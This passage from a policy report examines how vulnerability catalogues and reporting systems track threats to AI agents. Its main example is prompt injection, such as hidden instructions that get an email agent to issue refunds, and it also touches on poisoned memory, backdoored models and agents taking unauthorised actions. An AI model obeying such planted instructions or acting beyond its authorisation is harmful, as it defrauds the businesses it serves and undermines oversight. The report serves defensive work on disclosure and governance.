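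The most widely shared advice is joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which NSA (2026) dates to 30 April. CISA (2026) announced it the next day, noting that organisations were increasingly using agents in "mission-critical environments". The guidance came less than five months after OWASP's agentic Top 10 and more than five months before ATT&CK had a technique for prompt injection. Agencies can publish advice this quickly partly because it is not binding.

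*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, assess how it would affect their operations, and keep watching their agents after deployment. It also asks them to consider whether they need an agent at all. For repetitive tasks, an organisation might find a less risky solution or be able to drop a low-value task altogether. For example, a shop that handles every refund request with a simple form doesn't need to classify the injections that could fool a refund agent. A catalogue of attacks would be unlikely to include this useful advice.

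The law firm Reed Smith describes the guidance as focused on systems of several agents, which tests mostly leave out. In these systems, each agent has its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The actions the firm mentions are often ordinary, such as editing files and filling in forms.

### What European companies must do now

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, including companies that sell agents as software, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They report through a single online platform, which ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's guide *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), the platform was still not live on 29 June, less than three months before reporting became mandatory.

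The reporting duty also covers old products. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, most of the Act applies only to products sold from 11 December 2027 or substantially modified after that date, but reporting is an exception. A manufacturer must report exploited flaws it knows about even in products it no longer supports, though it doesn't have to search its old products for them.

This duty doesn't depend on a list of threats. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. If a company sells an email agent and learns that criminals are using hidden instructions to obtain refunds, it would have a hard time arguing that the agent isn't susceptible to such instructions. It would probably have to report the attacks even if the flaw has no CVE identifier or exact match in CWE.

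These reports could also give ATT&CK's editors evidence of real attacks, which victims seldom publish. But the reports go to national response teams and ENISA rather than to the public. The European Commission explains that a team can delay, on security grounds, passing a report to its counterparts in other countries. MITRE would see the evidence only if somebody chose to share it, perhaps with the company's name hidden.

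Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, doesn't bind anyone yet. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). When the first duties start, the Act's list of threats will be almost three and a half years old, and parts of it will be more than six.

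The delay gives the committee time to improve prEN 18282. The committee could expand the page on generative AI to cover agents' memory, tools and permissions without waiting for legislators, because the Act's general duty is broad enough to include them. Companies would benefit from having the final standard well before December 2027, since a recruitment agent that goes on sale that month will have been designed long before.

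## Proposals for keeping AI threat frameworks current

A standards committee that wants to add threats involving agents' memory and tools to its list would currently have to consult at least six catalogues (CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, ATLAS and two from OWASP). These catalogues change on different dates and often describe the same attack differently. People who want to improve this disagree mainly about whether AI threats belong in the older catalogues or in separate ones.

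### Extending the old catalogues or building new ones

The best reason to extend CVE, CWE and ATT&CK is that people already use them. A flaw with a CVE identifier can show up in a scanner's results and on CISA's list with a deadline for fixing it, while an entry in a new AI database reaches only those who know to look there. Palo Alto Networks expects new AI standards to be adopted fastest if they use the existing infrastructure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommends sharing AI vulnerabilities through existing mechanisms.

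*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. This view is close to CVE's own test, and it fits the finding that most published flaws in agents are familiar mistakes.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) made an early case for a separate process. They argued that problems in a model have to meet a statistical threshold, and that many concerns about AI, such as bias, aren't security vulnerabilities under the usual definition. They proposed the broader term "flaw". The false police tip illustrates both points, since no attacker was involved and nobody knows how often the model would do it again. A new catalogue could accept such an incident immediately, whereas changing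 CVE's definition would affect several hundred CNAs and every kind of software.

Palo Alto Networks believes that CVE also excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets, although the CNA rules do cover maliciously modified products.

The middle option is to keep separate lists and maintain mappings between them. This seems best because developers need to know which mistakes to avoid, testers need to know which attacks to try, and one entry can't serve both well. Roughly this arrangement already exists, but nobody is responsible for keeping all the mappings up to date.

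### One form for many recipients

Someone who finds that an agent obeys hidden instructions may need to report it to the agent's maker, the model's maker and several databases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that they collect very different information. MITRE's form for ATLAS has 53 fields, for example, while one of OpenAI's has seven. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Developers need to know whether a problem occurred on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, but most of the systems have no standard field for this.

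Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. The person reporting a flaw first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the software directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The remaining questions depend on these answers. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are required. The software then produces a report that other programs can read and, if the person agrees, sends it to the relevant developers, security agencies and databases.

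Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw includes any behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, even an implicit one, so people could use the form to report the false police tip as easily as the GitLab leak. Sending one report to several companies also makes sense for prompt injection, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's.

FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. The paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but the demo can send reports to only a few organisations, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling. They also say it isn't a tool for complying with reporting laws.

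A better reporting form doesn't ensure that companies act on the reports they receive. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%, presumably counting only the policies that mention them. Many FLARE-AI reports could therefore go to companies that don't consider the problem a vulnerability.

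### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, shows that a separate catalogue can fall dormant. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that it listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of particular cases, none from 2024.

AVID has since relaunched. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announces 277 new reports, a focus on general-purpose AI and agents, and plans for a release every one or two weeks. Almost all the early contributors had found filling in the long form a nuisance, so contributors can now give AVID's software a web address and get a draft report.

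The number of reports overstates the growth. In the list in AVID's *Database*, the first 58 reports for 2026 repeat CVE records. At least 51 more come from running one scanner against one version of the model Kimi K2, with a separate report for each kind of test. These results may help people who run that model, but they give little indication of whether anyone has found a new kind of threat.

AVID distinguishes reports, which cover single cases, from vulnerabilities, which are recurring types of failure. It won't add new vulnerabilities for now, because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. A taxonomy is mainly for naming recurring types of failure, so although AVID's caution is understandable, CVE's rule of assigning an identifier while people are still debating is more practical.

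### A sharing centre and a numbering authority

The AI Action Plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which companies would exchange intelligence about threats to AI. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA called its development an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, as reported in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

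Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group launched by the US government in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that AI has found. Most of these are probably ordinary software flaws, so the group could reduce duplicated work without adding to a list of threats to agents.

CISA, which pays for CVE and CWE, has been absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that this absence could make it harder for the task force to work with critical infrastructure operators. The government also risks building a channel for AI incidents that is not connected to the catalogues CISA already funds. Even a working AI-ISAC would help the public catalogues only if it passed cases on to them with the victims'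 names removed.

A plan from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, would use CVE itself. According to its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the CVE Program has authorised the Alliance as a CNA, but its initial scope covers only its own software tools. At the time of the April 2026 announcement, the Alliance therefore could not assign an identifier to a flaw in anyone else's agent. Its AI foundation is organising work with existing CNAs to coordinate agent vulnerabilities.

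A CNA with that wider scope could develop consistent answers to questions such as whether a refund flaw belongs to the email agent or to the model inside it. It might also label its records accurately, since specialising may have helped Wordfence to do so. But a product's maker normally gets the first chance to assign an identifier, so the specialist CNA would mostly handle agents whose makers have no CNA.

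### Six parts of a maintenance procedure

These proposals mostly concern how reports arrive. A full procedure would also have to cover what happens to an entry afterwards. Much of it already exists in one catalogue or another:

| Part | In use | Proposed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Intake from incidents | ATLAS case studies; public incident databases | FLARE-AI's routing to many recipients; the AI-ISAC |
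| Provisional entries with an evidence grade | Maturity labels in ATLAS; report types in AVID | Failure rates in every report on a model's outputs |
| Fixed releases and emergency updates | ATT&CK twice a year; ATLAS monthly | AVID every one or two weeks |
| Stable identifiers and retirement rules | MITRE's "revoked" and "deprecated" marks | |
| Mappings between lists | OWASP's mappings; AVID's Taxonomy Library | |
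| Review by testers and regulators after a release | | |

None of the organisations discussed above has proposed all six parts together. The combination and the time limits, costs and assignments of work suggested below are inferences from how the catalogues have worked so far.

### Collecting incidents

Better intake would help most with ordinary users' cases and failures without an attacker, which the catalogues mostly lack. Some of this material is already public in the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to figures Krawczyk and colleagues cite. But contributors don't have to classify incidents, and most reports have only basic details such as a title and date.

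Contributors could be required to choose a label from at least one threat list or to select "none fits". An editor looking for gaps could then start with the incidents marked "none fits". Most of the work would be checking labels and merging duplicates, since each incident has about four reports on average. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, could do some of this work for agents. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* already describes it as part of the reporting chain around FLARE-AI.

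AI companies can supply cases that outsiders never see. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, including unauthorised actions that did no harm. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that such reports don't show how often a model fails, or whether a customer's own system has the problem. These reports would still justify a provisional entry.

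Reporting remains largely voluntary in the United States. On 12 November, the AI task force discussed national reporting standards and ways to encourage critical infrastructure operators to report problems without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new duty to report. If a company worries about being sued over its agent's mistakes, legal protection might encourage it to report them more than a better form would.

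### Provisional entries

A provisional entry is a compromise between waiting for real attacks and adding a full entry too soon. It would include a permanent number for the threat, a short description, a grade for the evidence, and a label marking any suggested remedies as untested.

ATLAS and AVID grade different things. The maturity labels in ATLAS show how realistic the setting was, from a laboratory to a real attack. AVID's four types of report show how much someone has measured:

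- **Issue:** a judgement based on one or a few samples.
- **Advisory:** a judgement based on several incidents.
- **Measurement:** a result with data and a metric.
- **Detection:** a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

An entry for an agent failure should probably have both kinds of grade, because a tester might measure an injection's success rate precisely in a laboratory while the only evidence of a real theft is one company's account. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a system's outputs include how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts. The record would then include a figure such as "nine runs out of 43", and a tester who saw no failure in five runs would know not to conclude much from them.

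Grades are useful only if people apply them consistently. AVID classifies all 58 repeated CVE records as advisories, although a CVE record normally describes one flaw rather than several incidents.

Provisional entries create more work later, because someone has to return to each one. A sensible rule would be to confirm, revise or withdraw each entry within a year. Some early users would then have to relabel their records, as ATT&CK users did when MITRE removed T1562. MITRE could introduce this system in CWE without much change, since CWE's prompt injection entry is already marked "Incomplete". ATT&CK would need an exception to its evidence rule, and its users might reasonably object if provisional techniques weren't easy to filter out.

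### Release dates, numbers and mappings

Fixed release dates let companies plan, and MITRE can still add urgent techniques between major releases, as it did after SolarWinds. Published criteria for these additions would make them depend less on how famous an incident is. MITRE could require, for example, that attackers are using the technique, that no existing entry describes it, and that defenders could act on the information.

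Emergency updates should only add entries, because moving or removing old ones could break companies' alarms and reports. AVID's plan to release every week or two is reasonable for a collection of cases, but if definitions changed that often, anyone whose tests or contracts refer to them would struggle to keep up. Cases could therefore appear continuously, while definitions would normally change twice a year.

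OWASP could easily fix its numbering problem by giving each risk a permanent number and publishing its rank separately. Excessive agency could then move from sixth place to third without affecting old records. The numbering also affects FLARE-AI, whose list of flaw types draws on the OWASP lists. Without permanent numbers, a FLARE-AI report that cites LLM03 would need to state the edition.

Retired entries should stay online, marked with the date and reason they were retired and the number of any replacement. MITRE already does much of this for ATT&CK. AVID keeps its older records too, with a note that they date from when it covered AI more broadly.

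Mappings address the miscounting that occurs when one analyst records an injection in ATLAS and another uses ATT&CK. They take a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly. For six lists it is:

`6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15`

If every list mapped only to one central list, five mappings would be enough, but some detail would be lost at each step. A mapping from a CWE weakness to an ATT&CK technique should also be labeled "can enable" rather than "is the same as".

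AVID's Taxonomy Library lets each organisation attach its own classification to the same record, using a shared file format. If analysts labelled enough real cases under several lists, they could see from the overlaps which entries correspond in practice. AVID could host those cases, but whoever changes a list should have to publish the updated mapping on the same day, because they know best what changed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense already has experience of building such mappings.

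### Reviewing tests and rules

An updated list does little good if tests stay the same and rules still refer to an old edition. CAISI, AISI and standards committees could agree to review their tests or guidance within 90 days of each major release. They would publish either a change or a reason for making none. They would have to consider the new entries but wouldn't have to adopt them, so MITRE and OWASP wouldn't gain the power to create legal obligations. For example, a committee could conclude that a general requirement already covers a new way of poisoning an agent's memory.

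The workload would depend on how often the lists change. Reviewing every monthly ATLAS release would mean 12 reviews a year, and they would probably become a formality. Two reviews a year, plus one after any emergency update, seem more realistic. As a simpler first step, companies that test agents could state with every result which edition of a list they used and which entries they left out.

### How prompt injection would have fared

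Suppose that MITRE had answered every proposal for CWE within 90 days, and had published a provisional entry whenever someone had publicly demonstrated the attack. The first proposal for prompt injection arrived 196 days after the attack got its name, so an entry could have appeared after:

`196 + 90 = 286 days`

It took 799 days, so the procedure would have saved about 17 months. This assumes that the early proposal was good enough for a short provisional description, which is uncertain, and that MITRE had someone free to read it. Without extra staff, a deadline might only have led to quicker refusals.

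The first 196 days would have been harder to shorten. The demonstration was public, so an editor who followed researchers' posts could have started an entry within weeks. But few products let a language model take actions at the time, so the editor would have had to recognise early that a trick on GPT-3 mattered.

ATT&CK would have gained the most time, because a provisional technique could have gone into the April 2023 release, about seven months after the attack was named, instead of the October 2026 release. Its evidence grade would have stayed low until someone reported a real attack, and no procedure can make victims notice hidden instructions. If MITRE had wanted to keep its evidence rule, it could have linked ATT&CK to the ATLAS entry from October 2023, which would have given analysts a common label three years earlier.

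A scheduled review might also have settled whether indirect injection needs its own CWE entry. It would have helped the CNAs less, because CVE's AI working group still disagreed about basic terms in 2025. A review after OWASP's first list in August 2023 could have brought prompt injection to legislators' attention while they were still negotiating the AI Act, but only the legislators could have added it to the Act, and they would have had to agree on the wording.
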